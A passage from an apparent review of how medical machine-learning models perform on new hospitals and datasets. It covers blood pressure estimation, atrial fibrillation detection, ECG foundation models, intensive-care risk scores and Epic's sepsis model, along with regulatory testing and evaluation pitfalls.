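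### Whether a different range of pressures explains the errors

Moulaeifard and colleagues plotted the error of a model trained on surgery data against the earth mover's distance between the blood pressures in its training data and those in each new dataset. The error tended to grow with the distance, and they suggest that the difference in pressures, which would be label shift, may be a dominant cause of the poor transfer.

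The plot is weak evidence because it has only five points. BCG, the closest of the four outside datasets, had the lowest error, 10.1 mmHg, but there is no trend among the other three. Sensors was the farthest away, at 18.8 mmHg, but its error of 18.5 mmHg was about the same as that of PPGBP, which was 12.5 mmHg away. The error on the intensive-care patients in PulseDB was 20.3 mmHg, although their average pressure was only about 8 mmHg above that of the surgery patients. BCG also has a narrow spread of pressures, which lowers the MAE of any model.

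Label shift explains the results of the intensive-care models even less well. Their training patients had an average systolic pressure of 123 mmHg, which is closer to the average of every outside dataset than the surgery patients' 116. By that measure they should have transferred better than the surgery models, but they did much worse. On Sensors, always predicting 123 would give an MAE of about 20 mmHg, while these models had errors of 33 to 41. A model that stayed too close to its training average couldn't be that wrong, so the signals themselves must have differed in some way that made the predictions worse.

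The models failed on Sensors and UCI, but a difference between hospitals is unlikely to explain this. Sensors and the intensive-care part of PulseDB both come from MIMIC-III, and UCI comes from its predecessor. The models also did passably on surgery patients on another continent, whose recordings had gone through PulseDB's cleaning. Other researchers had selected and processed the Sensors and UCI recordings. This suggests a measurement shift caused by processing or window length, although Moulaeifard and colleagues didn't test for it.

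A developer can test for label shift directly. If it is the only change, a fixed model has the same average error at a given true pressure in every dataset. The expected MAE on the new data is then

Σ_b q_b × e_b

where e_b is the model's MAE on familiar patients in pressure range b, and q_b is the share of the new windows in that range. Suppose a model's error is 10 mmHg at normal pressures and 25 at high ones. With 20 percent high pressures its MAE is 13, and with 50 percent it should be 17.5. If the new dataset shows 17.5, label shift is a sufficient explanation. If it shows 25, the other 7.5 mmHg must come from changed signals at the same true pressure.

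That test can't separate concept shift from measurement shift. To separate them, researchers would have to keep either the people or the equipment the same. They could shorten PulseDB windows to 2.1 seconds, apply the other dataset's filters and see how far the error rises. They could also put both sensors on the same people. An error that remains when the equipment and processing are the same would point to differences between the people, such as stiffer arteries or drugs that tighten the blood vessels.

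### Reweighting by pressure

Moulaeifard and colleagues also tried to correct the label shift. They divided the pressures into ranges and gave each training window a weight:

w = max(1, share of the range in the new data / share of the range in the training data)

If high pressures make up 5 percent of the training windows and 20 percent of the new ones, each high-pressure training window counts four times. The weight never falls below 1, so windows that are too common in training still count once. If low pressures in the same example make up 20 percent of the training windows and 5 percent of the new ones, they still make up 17 percent of the training data after reweighting. The method needs the distribution of pressures among the new patients, but not their individual recordings. The researchers took that distribution from the test data, but a developer would have to estimate it.

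Within PulseDB, the systolic error fell by 0.36 mmHg on average. On the outside datasets it fell by an average of 2.66 mmHg, but the change varied widely between models. The error fell by about 10 mmHg for the intensive-care models and 1.3 mmHg for the surgery models, and rose by 3.7 mmHg for the combined models. In all, 40 of 72 comparisons improved.

Reweighting helped most in the models whose errors label shift explains least, so it is hard to attribute the gain to the correction for label shift. Changing the weights may have altered those networks in other ways, and they had much more error to remove. After reweighting, one of them still had errors of 23 mmHg on Sensors and 46 mmHg on PPGBP.

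Networks trained the same way from different random starting points can have almost the same error on data like their training data but quite different errors on other datasets. *Uncertainty Reliability Under Domain Shift*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, therefore reports the median of five training runs for each version. Its median systolic errors on UCI were about 19 to 22 mmHg, compared with 25.1 for a similar network in the 2025 study. Differences of a few mmHg between the earlier results may be partly due to the random starting points, but the 20 mmHg failures of the intensive-care models are not.

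### Stated uncertainty on external data

A wrong estimate is less dangerous if the device also flags it as unreliable. The follow-up tested this with networks that output a standard deviation along with each pressure. On new surgery patients, a single network's predicted standard deviation was 10.9 mmHg. If its errors followed a bell curve of that width, its MAE would be 8.7 mmHg, but it was 12.8. On PPGBP, the predicted standard deviation was 12.6 mmHg, which would give an MAE of 10.0, but the actual MAE was 19.3. The error was 51 percent higher on PPGBP than on the surgery patients, while the predicted standard deviation was 15 percent higher.

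Training five networks and comparing their predictions worked better. The standard deviation of the predictions was 4.0 mmHg on familiar data and 10.7 mmHg on PPGBP, so disagreement between the networks gives some warning that a recording is unfamiliar. Averaging the five predictions also lowered the error on PPGBP to 16.8 mmHg.

Developers can also widen or narrow the stated intervals to fit the errors on held-out patients, here 45 surgery patients. A common method, conformal prediction, guarantees that the intervals contain the true value as often as promised if the new data resemble the held-out data, which external data may not. The researchers scored the intervals by their width plus a penalty for true values outside them, which for a 95 percent interval is 40 points per mmHg. Lower scores are better. The best method for each dataset scored 62 on new surgery patients and 58 on BCG, but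 89 on PPGBP, 98 on Sensors and 106 on UCI. The researchers compared methods by resampling windows rather than people, so some of the small differences they call significant may be due to chance.

### How standards bodies and regulators want cuffless devices tested

An MAE of 14 mmHg is far above what the standards for blood pressure devices allow. Garrett, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Optical methods for cuffless blood pressure measurements*, describe the joint international standard of 2018, which requires at least 85 people, a mean error of no more than 5 mmHg and a standard deviation of no more than 8 mmHg. If there is no bias, a standard deviation of 8 mmHg corresponds to an MAE of about 6.4 mmHg.

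That standard suits cuffs, which measure the pressure afresh each time. But a cuffless device calibrated with a cuff reading can do well at rest by staying close to that reading. The European Society of Hypertension therefore recommended six tests in 2023, including one before and after drug treatment, one awake and asleep, and one with exercise. Garrett and colleagues know of only two purely optical cuffless devices that the FDA has cleared, BioBeat and Aktiia's G0. The FDA cleared both under standards written for cuffs, which Garrett and colleagues think may not be enough to show accuracy in daily use.

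The FDA's draft guidance of January 23, 2026, recommends up to three tests, depending on the device:

- A static test, at rest soon after setup, for every device that reports an actual pressure.
- A stability test for devices that start from a cuff reading. If the label promises 28 days of accuracy, the maker should test again around day 14 and on day 28.
- A change test for devices that rely on a cuff reading or on personal details such as age. At least 30 percent of the systolic readings should be 15 mmHg or more above the starting value, and at least 30 percent should be 15 or more below it.

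Each test separately requires a mean error within 5 mmHg and a standard deviation below 8 mmHg, and makers shouldn't pool the results. A device that only repeated its starting value would fail the change test. Even if 60 percent of readings had changed by 15 mmHg and the other 40 percent hadn't changed, its errors would have a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 15²), or 11.6 mmHg.

The draft also recommends enrolling 85 people aged 21 to 50 and typically 85 more for each special group the device will serve, such as people over 50, people with irregular heartbeats, pregnant women or patients on drugs that act on the blood vessels. Each of three skin-tone ranges should make up at least a quarter of the participants. Such trials test the finished device on newly recruited people, so they could expose a model that works only on recordings from the hospital that supplied its training data.

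The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is preparing a separate standard for cuffless devices that take intermittent readings. *Non-invasive sphygmomanometers* (2026) was a committee draft when its ballot opened on August 19, 2026. It covers devices with and without calibration, for use at home, in clinics and during stress tests.

Some products may avoid these tests. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that the FDA may now treat wearables that estimate blood pressure with optical sensors as general wellness products if their output serves only wellness purposes. The maker of such a watch could then sell it without showing the agency how accurate its blood pressure readings are.

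### Atrial fibrillation at other hospitals

Models that detect atrial fibrillation transfer more easily between datasets because doctors diagnose the condition from the ECG itself. The intervals between beats become irregular, and the small P wave that normally comes before each beat disappears. These signs are the same in Boston and Shanghai, unlike the link between pulse wave and blood pressure.

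Mishra, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *A Fast and Generalizable Deep Neural Network*, trained a network on 67,432 ECGs from a single collection and tested it, without adjustment, on six public collections with more than 1.25 million recordings. Its AUROC ranged from 0.960 to 0.999, and was 0.966 on the 800,034 recordings of MIMIC-IV, a later release of the Boston hospital's data. There, it detected 75.3 percent of atrial fibrillation cases and correctly ruled out the condition in 97.7 percent of the other recordings. The researchers calculated uncertainty by patient where they could, which matters because one set of 173,630 windows came from only 105 people.

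The network appears to use the right part of the signal. Blanking the interval where the P wave should be lowered AUROC by 0.268, while blanking the same amount of signal at random lowered it by 0.014. Three much simpler networks trained on the same data transferred about as well, so the good result is probably due more to the task and the training data than to the network's design.

The network's ranking of patients transferred to other datasets better than its decision threshold did. On CODE-15, a Brazilian collection, it detected only 58 percent of cases, although its AUROC was 0.960. Among 1,000 people in that collection, it would find 12 of the roughly 20 with atrial fibrillation and raise 7 false alarms. On a set of tape recordings from the 1970s, it detected 99 percent of cases but wrongly flagged about 10 percent of the windows without atrial fibrillation. Its predicted probabilities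 were well calibrated on five of the six collections. On MIMIC-IV, the average predicted risk was 9.7 percent and the true rate was 9.8 percent. On the tape recordings, however, the average predicted risk was 19.7 percent and the true rate was 8.9 percent.

Some of the apparent errors came from the labels. One Chinese database has 7,615 recordings labeled atrial flutter and none labeled atrial fibrillation, a related rhythm that is much more common. The network gave these recordings a median fibrillation probability of 0.992, compared with 0.199 and 0.004 for flutter recordings in two other databases. The Chinese database had probably used the flutter code for both rhythms, so the same signal had a different label there than elsewhere, which looks like concept shift. These recordings accounted for 88 percent of the false positives in that collection. When Mishra and colleagues left them out,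 the AUROC hardly changed.

### Training on one hospital or many

Mishra and colleagues first trained a network on 237,921 recordings from six datasets. Its accuracy was 97.5 percent on held-out data from those datasets and 95.7 percent on MIMIC-IV, where labeling every recording normal would be about 90 percent accurate. The 97.5 percent may be too high because one of the six datasets contains two of the others, so the same recording could have been in both the training and test data.

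The researchers preferred the model trained on one collection, but they used a threshold of 0.5 for it and 0.7 for the union model. With both at 0.7, the single-source model detected 72.3 percent of cases on MIMIC-IV and correctly ruled out the diagnosis in 98.1 percent of the rest, while the union model detected 70.4 percent and ruled it out in 98.5 percent. The results are practically the same, although the single-source model had less than a quarter as many training recordings. This shows that one well-chosen source can be enough for this diagnosis, but it doesn't show that one source is better than many.

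Pooling data from several hospitals can harm foundation models, which learn general features from a large unlabeled collection before anyone trains them for a particular task. In *Data distribution impacts the performance and generalisability of contrastive learning-based foundation models*, Khattak, Patlatzoglou and colleagues (2025) studied such models using 5.2 million ECGs from Boston, Nashville, Brazil and Shanghai. They pretrained a network to give similar outputs for two ECGs from the same person and different outputs for ECGs from different people. They then trained a smaller network to predict age or sex from these outputs.

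Pooled pretraining worked best when training and testing used the same population. The average age error was 7.9 years, compared with 8.2 to 8.4 after pretraining on a single population. But when the age predictor was trained on Boston patients and tested on ECGs from Brazil, its error was 24.0 years. Always guessing 55 would give an error of 17.5 years if adults' ages were spread evenly from 20 to 90. The AUROC for sex fell to 0.598, close to guessing. Both results came after pretraining that had included unlabeled ECGs from Brazil.

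Khattak and colleagues found that the pooled network's outputs formed clusters that seemed to follow the recording equipment more than the patients' ethnicity, probably because differences between machines make it easy to tell two people apart when a training batch mixes hospitals. They therefore trained another network on batches that each came from a single hospital. The age error fell from 24.0 to 7.9 years in Brazil and from 14.5 to 7.2 in Shanghai. This is better evidence than the clusters because it shows that changing how the pretraining mixed hospitals removed most of the loss of accuracy. Age and sex have the same definition everywhere, so differences in diagnostic practice can't explain the failure.

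### From twelve leads to one

A hospital ECG usually records twelve leads, each showing the heart's electrical activity from a different angle, while a watch or patch records one or two. The PhysioNet challenges were public competitions that kept some test data and one data source hidden from entrants, and the 2021 challenge tested how well models work with fewer leads. In *An ECG foundation model for zero-shot transfer*, Coppola, Fiorini and colleagues (2026) report that scores differed by less than 2 percent between twelve leads and two, but they note that entrants knew which leads to expect and trained models for them. The two-lead recordings were also hospital ECGs with ten leads removed, so they had none of the noise or unusual electrode positions of a home device.

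Mishra and colleagues simulated missing leads in a similar way, but used a single model trained with randomly missing leads. On one large collection, its AUROC for detecting atrial fibrillation was 0.978 with twelve leads, 0.977 with six random ones and 0.963 with two. Lead II alone, which runs roughly along the path of the P wave's electrical signal, gave 0.968, but lead I gave 0.932 and lead III 0.779. How well a one-lead device detects atrial fibrillation therefore depends on which lead it records.

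Coppola and colleagues trained seven published foundation models for diagnosis on twelve-lead ECGs alone, then tested them on recordings from a handheld recorder and an adhesive patch. The average AUROC over the rhythm labels ranged from 0.41 to 0.81 on the handheld recorder and from 0.48 to 0.70 on the patch. Six of the seven models need twelve input channels, so the researchers filled the missing ones with zeros. The patch lead matches none of the standard twelve, and the results depended on which channel they put it in. For one model, the AUROC on the same patch recordings ranged from 0.50 to 0.82 depending on the channel.

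Their own model, RELAY, takes only the recorded leads as input and doesn't need to know which ones they are. Without training on any device recordings, it reached an AUROC of 0.88 on the handheld recorder and 0.82 on the patch. In a controlled comparison, filling missing leads with zeros lowered RELAY's AUROC by about 0.06, and most of the loss arose when the model was in use rather than during pretraining. Developers can avoid that part of the loss by changing how the model receives its input.

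Results also differed between diagnoses. One of the seven older models reached 0.88 for atrial fibrillation on the handheld recorder, slightly above RELAY's 0.86. None of the seven exceeded 0.58 on the patch for extra beats that start in the heart's upper chambers.

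## Hospital models at new hospitals and in use

Unlike an ECG recording, a hospital chart reflects the staff's decisions as well as the patient's condition. Staff decide when to take a blood sample, start a drug or move a patient to intensive care. Models that use charts to predict death, kidney injury or sepsis (organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection) learn from both the decisions and the condition. Hospitals make these decisions differently, so a model can fail at a new hospital even if the patients and monitors are the same.

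### How a test order becomes a predictor

Wards usually take blood in the early morning so that the results are ready for the doctors' rounds three or four hours later. A sample taken at another time often means that someone was worried about the patient. According to the review *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, the time of day at which staff order a test predicts death, in some cases better than the test result does.

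Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients will develop sepsis. Staff at one hospital order a lactate test for 80 of them and for 90 of the other 900. The risk is then 80 of 170, or 47 percent, for patients with an order and 20 of 830, or 2 percent, for those without one. A model whose only input was whether staff had ordered the test would have an AUROC of 0.85 without using any measured value. At a second hospital, staff order the test for everyone. The same model would give all 1,000 patients a risk of 47 percent, although the true rate is still 10 percent, and its AUROC would be 0.5.

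Some developers deliberately give their models this information. Hourani, Jakubowska and Małyszko (2026), in *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time*, left missing test results blank instead of estimating them, so that their model could learn from which tests staff had and hadn't ordered. That makes sense at a single hospital, where a doctor's worry is evidence that a patient is ill. But the model's predictions then partly reflect what the doctor already suspects, and its score depends on how doctors at that hospital order tests.

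The outcome can also depend on local decisions. *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index* tested models that predict whether a child in hospital will need intensive care. The models were built from a multi-hospital database and had done very well on separate multi-hospital data, but they did much worse at a single new site. Models built the same way from that site's own records did very well there. Whether a child goes to intensive care depends on free beds, the number of nurses and local rules, which the researchers think explains the large drop. Death has the same definition everywhere, so models that predict it should transfer more easily.

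### Four sources of intensive-care data

In *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023) measured how much such differences matter. They converted 334,812 intensive-care stays from four public sources to a common format, then excluded children and stays with too little data, which left 311,400. Three of the sources were single hospitals in Amsterdam, Switzerland and Boston (MIMIC-IV). The fourth, eICU, covers 208 US hospitals.

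The patients differed between datasets. In Amsterdam, 72 percent of admissions were surgical, while in eICU 79 percent were medical. The median stay was 24 hours at the European hospitals and 42 to 48 hours in the US data. Among the stays used to predict death, 15.8 percent of patients died in Amsterdam and 5.5 percent in eICU.

The models were neural networks that took hourly values of 52 variables, mostly vital signs and blood tests, along with markers showing which values were missing. They estimated the risk of death once, after 24 hours in intensive care. For kidney injury and sepsis, they predicted every hour whether the condition would begin within the next six hours.

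Models tested on data from their own source had AUROCs of 0.838 to 0.869 for death, 0.823 to 0.866 for kidney injury and 0.749 to 0.824 for sepsis. AUROC usually fell on data from other sources, by as much as 0.21 when a kidney-injury model from Amsterdam was tested on eICU. Models from Boston and eICU transferred better, especially to each other's data.

Rockenschaub and colleagues then trained models on three sources together and tested them on the fourth. These pooled models usually did about as well as the best model from a single outside source. This is useful because a hospital can't know in advance which outside source will suit it. The table compares pooled and locally trained models for the sources where the local models did best and worst on each outcome.

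| Outcome and test data | Trained locally | Trained on the other three sources |
|---|---|---|
| Death, Boston | 0.861 | 0.833 |
| Death, Switzerland | 0.842 | 0.791 |
| Kidney injury, Amsterdam | 0.885 | 0.856 |
| Kidney injury, Switzerland | 0.826 | 0.683 |
| Sepsis, Boston | 0.816 | 0.787 |
| Sepsis, eICU | 0.741 | 0.711 |

The paper gives slightly different values for the same local models in different places, so gaps of 0.01 or 0.02 mean little. The pooled model's AUROC was 0.03 to 0.05 lower than the local model's in five of the six rows, and 0.14 lower in the sixth, kidney injury in Switzerland. Models trained on all four sources, including the test hospital, generally did at least as well as local models.

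The local scores may overstate what a hospital could gain. A local model can learn local ordering habits, which improve its score but may give doctors little new information. The researchers also split the data by stay rather than by patient. The Boston data contain 75,652 stays from 53,090 patients, so some patients were probably in both the training and test sets. The same may be true of the Swiss data, which don't identify patients.

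### A sepsis score that only looked stable

A sepsis model trained on eICU had an AUROC of 0.749 on eICU data and 0.769 in Boston. A model trained in Boston reached 0.824 on the same Boston patients, 0.055 higher than the eICU model. The eICU model's two scores alone don't show this loss because sepsis was easier to predict in Boston. Rockenschaub and colleagues therefore recommend training a model on the new hospital's data for comparison whenever there are enough patients.

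Part of that loss may come from the labels. Sepsis normally requires a suspected infection, which the researchers defined as antibiotics plus a laboratory culture. The eICU and Swiss records contain little or no information about cultures, so for those datasets the researchers counted antibiotics alone. A patient who received antibiotics as a precaution could therefore count as a sepsis case in eICU but not in Boston. The researchers also left out 80 of the 208 eICU hospitals because their records contained no sepsis cases, which more likely reflects poor recording than an absence of sepsis.

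The pooled models also often overestimated the risk, even when their AUROC was good. A likely reason is that the outcome was more common in the training data. Among the stays used to predict death, about 8.7 percent of patients died in the three sources other than eICU, compared with 5.5 percent in eICU. A hospital can often correct this by using data from a modest number of its own patients to fit a formula that shifts and rescales the risks. The correction doesn't change how patients rank by risk, so it can't improve the AUROC.

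### Training methods designed for new hospitals

Rockenschaub and colleagues also tested five training methods meant to help models work at hospitals not seen in training. All five favor relationships that hold at every training hospital. The table gives the average AUROC over twelve tests (three outcomes at four test sources) and the largest gain and loss in a single test compared with ordinary pooled training.

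| Method | What it encourages | Average AUROC | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pooled training | low average error | 0.79 | – | – |
| GroupDRO | low error on the worst source | 0.79 | 0.015 | 0.014 |
| CORAL | similar internal signals for each source | 0.78 | 0.030 | 0.081 |
| MLDG | updates that also help a source set aside for practice | 0.78 | 0.010 | 0.061 |
| VREx | equal error on every source | 0.75 | 0.071 | 0.148 |
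| Fishr | similar learning steps for each source | 0.67 | 0.047 | 0.203 |

None of the methods was consistently better than ordinary training. VREx raised the AUROC for kidney injury in Switzerland from 0.683 to 0.754, the largest gain of all, but lowered it for the same outcome in eICU from 0.804 to 0.656. A developer can't know whether it will help or hurt at the next hospital. GroupDRO was the safest, and its advantage was statistically significant in two of the twelve tests. However, the significance threshold was a lenient 0.1, so about six of the 60 comparisons would look significant by chance even if all the methods were equally good.

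With a method like VREx, a model can have equal error on every source by being equally poor on all of them. With only three training sources, a relationship that holds in Amsterdam, Boston and Switzerland may also be a coincidence, which the training method cannot detect. Rockenschaub and colleagues suggest that more sources might help these methods, though ordinary training would improve too. A large earlier comparison on images also found no consistent benefit from such methods. The results are good evidence against relying on these five methods when there are only a few hospitals to learn from, but little evidence of what the methods could do with hundreds.

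### Where transfer worked

Models have transferred well between hospitals in eICU. In *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018) used 50,106 stays from 46 of its hospitals. They trained a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, on half of the hospitals to predict death from the first day's data. Cross-validation on the training hospitals gave an AUROC of 0.854, and the AUROCs at the unseen hospitals were spread around that value, from 0.688 to 0.933.

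Much of this spread could be due to chance. At a hospital with 500 patients and 40 deaths, a model with a true AUROC of 0.85 would usually score between about 0.77 and 0.93. The lowest result is harder to explain by chance. Across hospitals, deaths also ranged from 56 to 143 percent of the number the model predicted, so a hospital that used the predictions to judge its own care could draw the wrong conclusion.

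Johnson and colleagues then compared the transferred model with local models at the largest test hospital. The transferred model had an AUROC of 0.849, while a local model started at 0.614 and reached only 0.796 after training on 2,400 patients. In the study by Rockenschaub and colleagues, local models usually performed better, but each source had at least 10,000 stays. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, which compared models from a European university hospital and MIMIC-IV, also found that outside data are useful only when local data are scarce or unavailable. In that study, simple models also transferred more reliably than complex ones, which often fitted local patterns too closely.

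*ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* describes a Dutch tool that estimates whether a patient will have to return to intensive care after leaving it. Three hospitals already use it, each with a model trained on its own records. According to the paper, setting this up at each hospital takes time and money, and hospitals with few patients may not have enough data.

A more recent kidney-injury score, by Hourani and colleagues, also transferred well. They trained boosted decision trees on 51,833 stays from MIMIC-IV and eICU. Every six hours, the model uses the previous 12 hours of data to estimate whether kidney injury will begin during a 24-hour period that starts two hours later. Its AUROC was 0.88 in cross-validation, 0.84 on 3,346 Boston stays during the pandemic (2020 to 2022), and 0.82 on 2,993 stays at seven eICU hospitals in the US Northeast.

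The pandemic test differed substantially from the training data. Neurology units accounted for 49 percent of its prediction windows, up from 14 percent in training, and kidney injury was more common. The seven Northeast hospitals were new to the model, but it had trained on eICU hospitals from the rest of the country, whose records came from the same database and the same two years. The result supports using the score at similar hospitals. It is weaker evidence for a hospital in Europe with different records, and the three scores don't show whether a local model would have done better.

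### Why the results differ

The kidney-injury model from Amsterdam that did so badly on eICU was trained on data from one hospital in another country, whereas Hourani and colleagues' model was trained on data from many hospitals in the same database as the test hospitals. When the training set is large and varied, a new hospital is more likely to resemble at least one of the training hospitals. Earlier researchers had divided eICU by US region to study transfer and found that ordinary models already worked well across regions, which left little for special methods to improve. Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2024) conclude in *The Impact of Multi-Institution Datasets on the Generalizability of Machine Learning*, the journal version of their study, that good performance at a new hospital still depended on having compatible hospitals in the training data.

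Tan, Froese and colleagues (2026) show how hard it is to transfer a model between dissimilar hospitals in *Evaluating the generalisability of LiSep LSTM for early prediction of septic shock*. They took an existing network for predicting septic shock, in which blood pressure stays low despite fluids, and trained it on data from Boston (MIMIC-III), Amsterdam or both. The table shows the AUROC.

| Training data | Tested in Boston | Tested in Amsterdam |
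|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Amsterdam | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Both | 0.75 | 0.84 |

The 0.83 comes from the network's original developers, not the new study, so the comparison in Boston is less exact. Transfer was poor in both directions, and worst from Amsterdam to Boston. Pooling the data worked better than using only the other hospital's data, but local data alone worked best at both hospitals. Rockenschaub and colleagues, by contrast, found that adding outside data to local data generally did no harm.

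The hospitals' records differed in ways that could explain this. The blood test for urea, a waste product that the kidneys remove, was missing in 86.5 percent of the Amsterdam data and 0.5 percent of the Boston data. The Amsterdam data also give ages only in groups, to protect privacy. Tan and colleagues rescaled each hospital's values using its own average and spread. This removes a constant difference between two laboratories' instruments, but it can't supply results that nobody recorded. Johnson and colleagues had also tried rescaling by hospital and saw no noticeable benefit.

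The share of hours labeled as septic shock was 8.8 percent in Boston and 0.55 percent in Amsterdam, a sixteenfold difference. It seems unlikely that Boston's patients were that much sicker, since Rockenschaub and colleagues found sepsis in 5.6 percent of Boston stays and 4.2 percent of Amsterdam stays. Tan and colleagues identified infections from diagnosis codes or from notes that mentioned sepsis, and two hospitals may well use codes and notes differently.

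Such a large difference in rates can make summary scores misleading. When Tan and colleagues mixed the two test sets, the pooled model's AUROC was 0.86, higher than at either hospital alone. In the mixed set, many of the pairs that the AUROC counts consist of a Boston case and an Amsterdam non-case. A model ranks those pairs correctly if it gives everyone in Boston a higher risk, which doesn't help a doctor at either hospital.

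The Brier score, which averages the squared difference between predicted risk and outcome, has a similar weakness. Lower is better, and the Amsterdam model scored 0.087 in Boston, compared with 0.094 for the Boston model. But since about 8.8 percent of the Boston cases were positive, a model that gave everyone a risk of zero would score about 0.088. The Amsterdam model had learned that septic shock is very rare, so it predicted near-zero risks, which scored well although it could barely separate patients with septic shock from those without it. When the Boston model was tested in Amsterdam, it caught 90 percent of cases, but only about one alarm in 79 was correct.

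All these data come from the United States and Europe. Rockenschaub and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings apply elsewhere, for instance in Asia. *Towards Foundation Models* (2024), which describes a harmonized collection of intensive-care data from several countries, argues that a model must be trained on highly diverse patients to work across hospitals and countries. Adding countries would also add more ways of ordering tests and recording diagnoses, so matching definitions would take more work.

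### The Epic sepsis model

Researchers have also evaluated a sepsis model while hospitals were using it. Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to more than half of US hospitals, released the model in 2018 after training it on combined data from three health organizations. The model regularly gives each patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays of 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Sepsis occurred in 7 percent of the stays. The model's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. With an alert threshold of 6, the model raised alerts for 18 percent of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67 percent. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who hadn't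 received antibiotics in time, the patients an alert could help most.

The difference from Epic's figures came largely from definitions, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use differently, and dated its onset to when a doctor acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used criteria closer to those of US health agencies and didn't count alerts that came after a doctor had acted. A patient who triggered an alert had a 12 percent chance of having sepsis later in the stay.

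Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, studied the timing more closely at the same hospitals, using 77,582 stays. They kept the model and patients the same and changed only which scores they counted.

| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
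| Until the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until staff ordered a related test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85 percent of the stays with sepsis, staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the sepsis criteria. The model used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had already acted. When only the scores from before these orders were counted, the model did no better than guessing.

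Some of the fall has other causes. The researchers used the highest score in each stay, and a patient who develops sepsis a few hours after admission has had fewer scores, and so fewer chances of a high one, than a patient scored for several days. The model also has less information early in a stay. Under the same change, a simple comparison model that didn't use doctors' orders fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The Epic model's larger fall suggests that it did depend on the orders, but even the model that ignored them predicted poorly at that stage.

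The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model was less accurate at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients.

### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022, which uses boosted decision trees and can be adjusted to each hospital's past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four US health systems, all of which had adjusted it to their own patients before using it. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organizations still had the old one.

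| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |

The new version did better at every site than the old one, whose AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But a score of 30 was well above the alert threshold that Michigan needed and below the one that Emory needed. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases or get far too many alerts, even though the AUROC was good at both. The model did best where most sepsis began in the emergency department, and these cases are probably easier to predict than sepsis that develops in patients already in hospital with other illnesses. Every site had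 adjusted the model, so the study can't show how well it transfers without local data.

Running the model on live records also revealed sepsis cases that it could not score reliably in time, a gap that tests on finished charts can hide. Scores from the first hour are unreliable until a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without one. This removed 30 percent of the sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed would lower the share caught from 60 to 42 percent. No model could have given much warning for these patients, but a hospital planning its staffing needs to know about them.

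The result also depends on whether researchers score whole stays or single predictions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found an AUROC of 0.86 for the second version when each hospital stay counted once, but 0.62 when each prediction did. The share of correct alerts fell from 14.5 percent to about 4 percent, which means roughly 24 false alerts for every true one. A stay counts as a success if the score was high at any time before sepsis began, even days earlier. Nurses and doctors receive alerts one by one, so the lower figures are closer to their experience, unless the hospital silences repeated alerts. Wong and colleagues found that silencing alerts for eight hours after each one would greatly reduce their number, though most of the remaining alerts would still be false.

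### When an alert changes the label

A model in use can change the outcomes that researchers later score it against. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients would develop sepsis without alerts. The model flags 200 patients, including 30 of the 50, so it catches 60 percent of the cases and 15 percent of its alerts are correct.

Now suppose staff respond to the alerts, and early antibiotics stop 10 of the 30 patients from meeting the sepsis criteria. The charts then show 40 sepsis cases, 20 of them flagged, so the model appears to catch 50 percent of cases and only 10 percent of its alerts appear correct. Its scores are worse because its alerts helped those 10 patients. Retraining the model on these charts would also teach it that similar patients are at low risk.

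The error can also go the other way. Sepsis labels usually require a culture and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt staff to order both. Suppose 20 of the 170 patients flagged by mistake have organ failure from another cause. If staff order cultures and antibiotics for them because of the alert, their charts meet the definition of sepsis. The model then appears to catch 50 of 70 cases, or 71 percent, and 25 percent of its alerts appear correct, although it is no better at finding infections.

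Wong and colleagues acknowledge that alerts may have inflated their results in this way. They found that sepsis rates at the four sites didn't change after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect less likely. But all four sites had already used alerts from the old version, so the earlier rates had the same problem. Once the new version was in use, the old one ran in the background without sending alerts, so any labels that alerts created would have favored the new version in the comparison. Its lead was probably too large for this to be the only reason, though.

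Running both versions silently would have avoided the problem, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. A hospital without a sepsis model could run one silently for a few months and use the results to choose a threshold before showing alerts to staff. To find out whether the alerts save lives, it would have to compare patients whose doctors receive them with similar patients whose doctors don't, and none of these evaluations of the Epic model did that.

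## Heart rate and behaviour recorded in daily life

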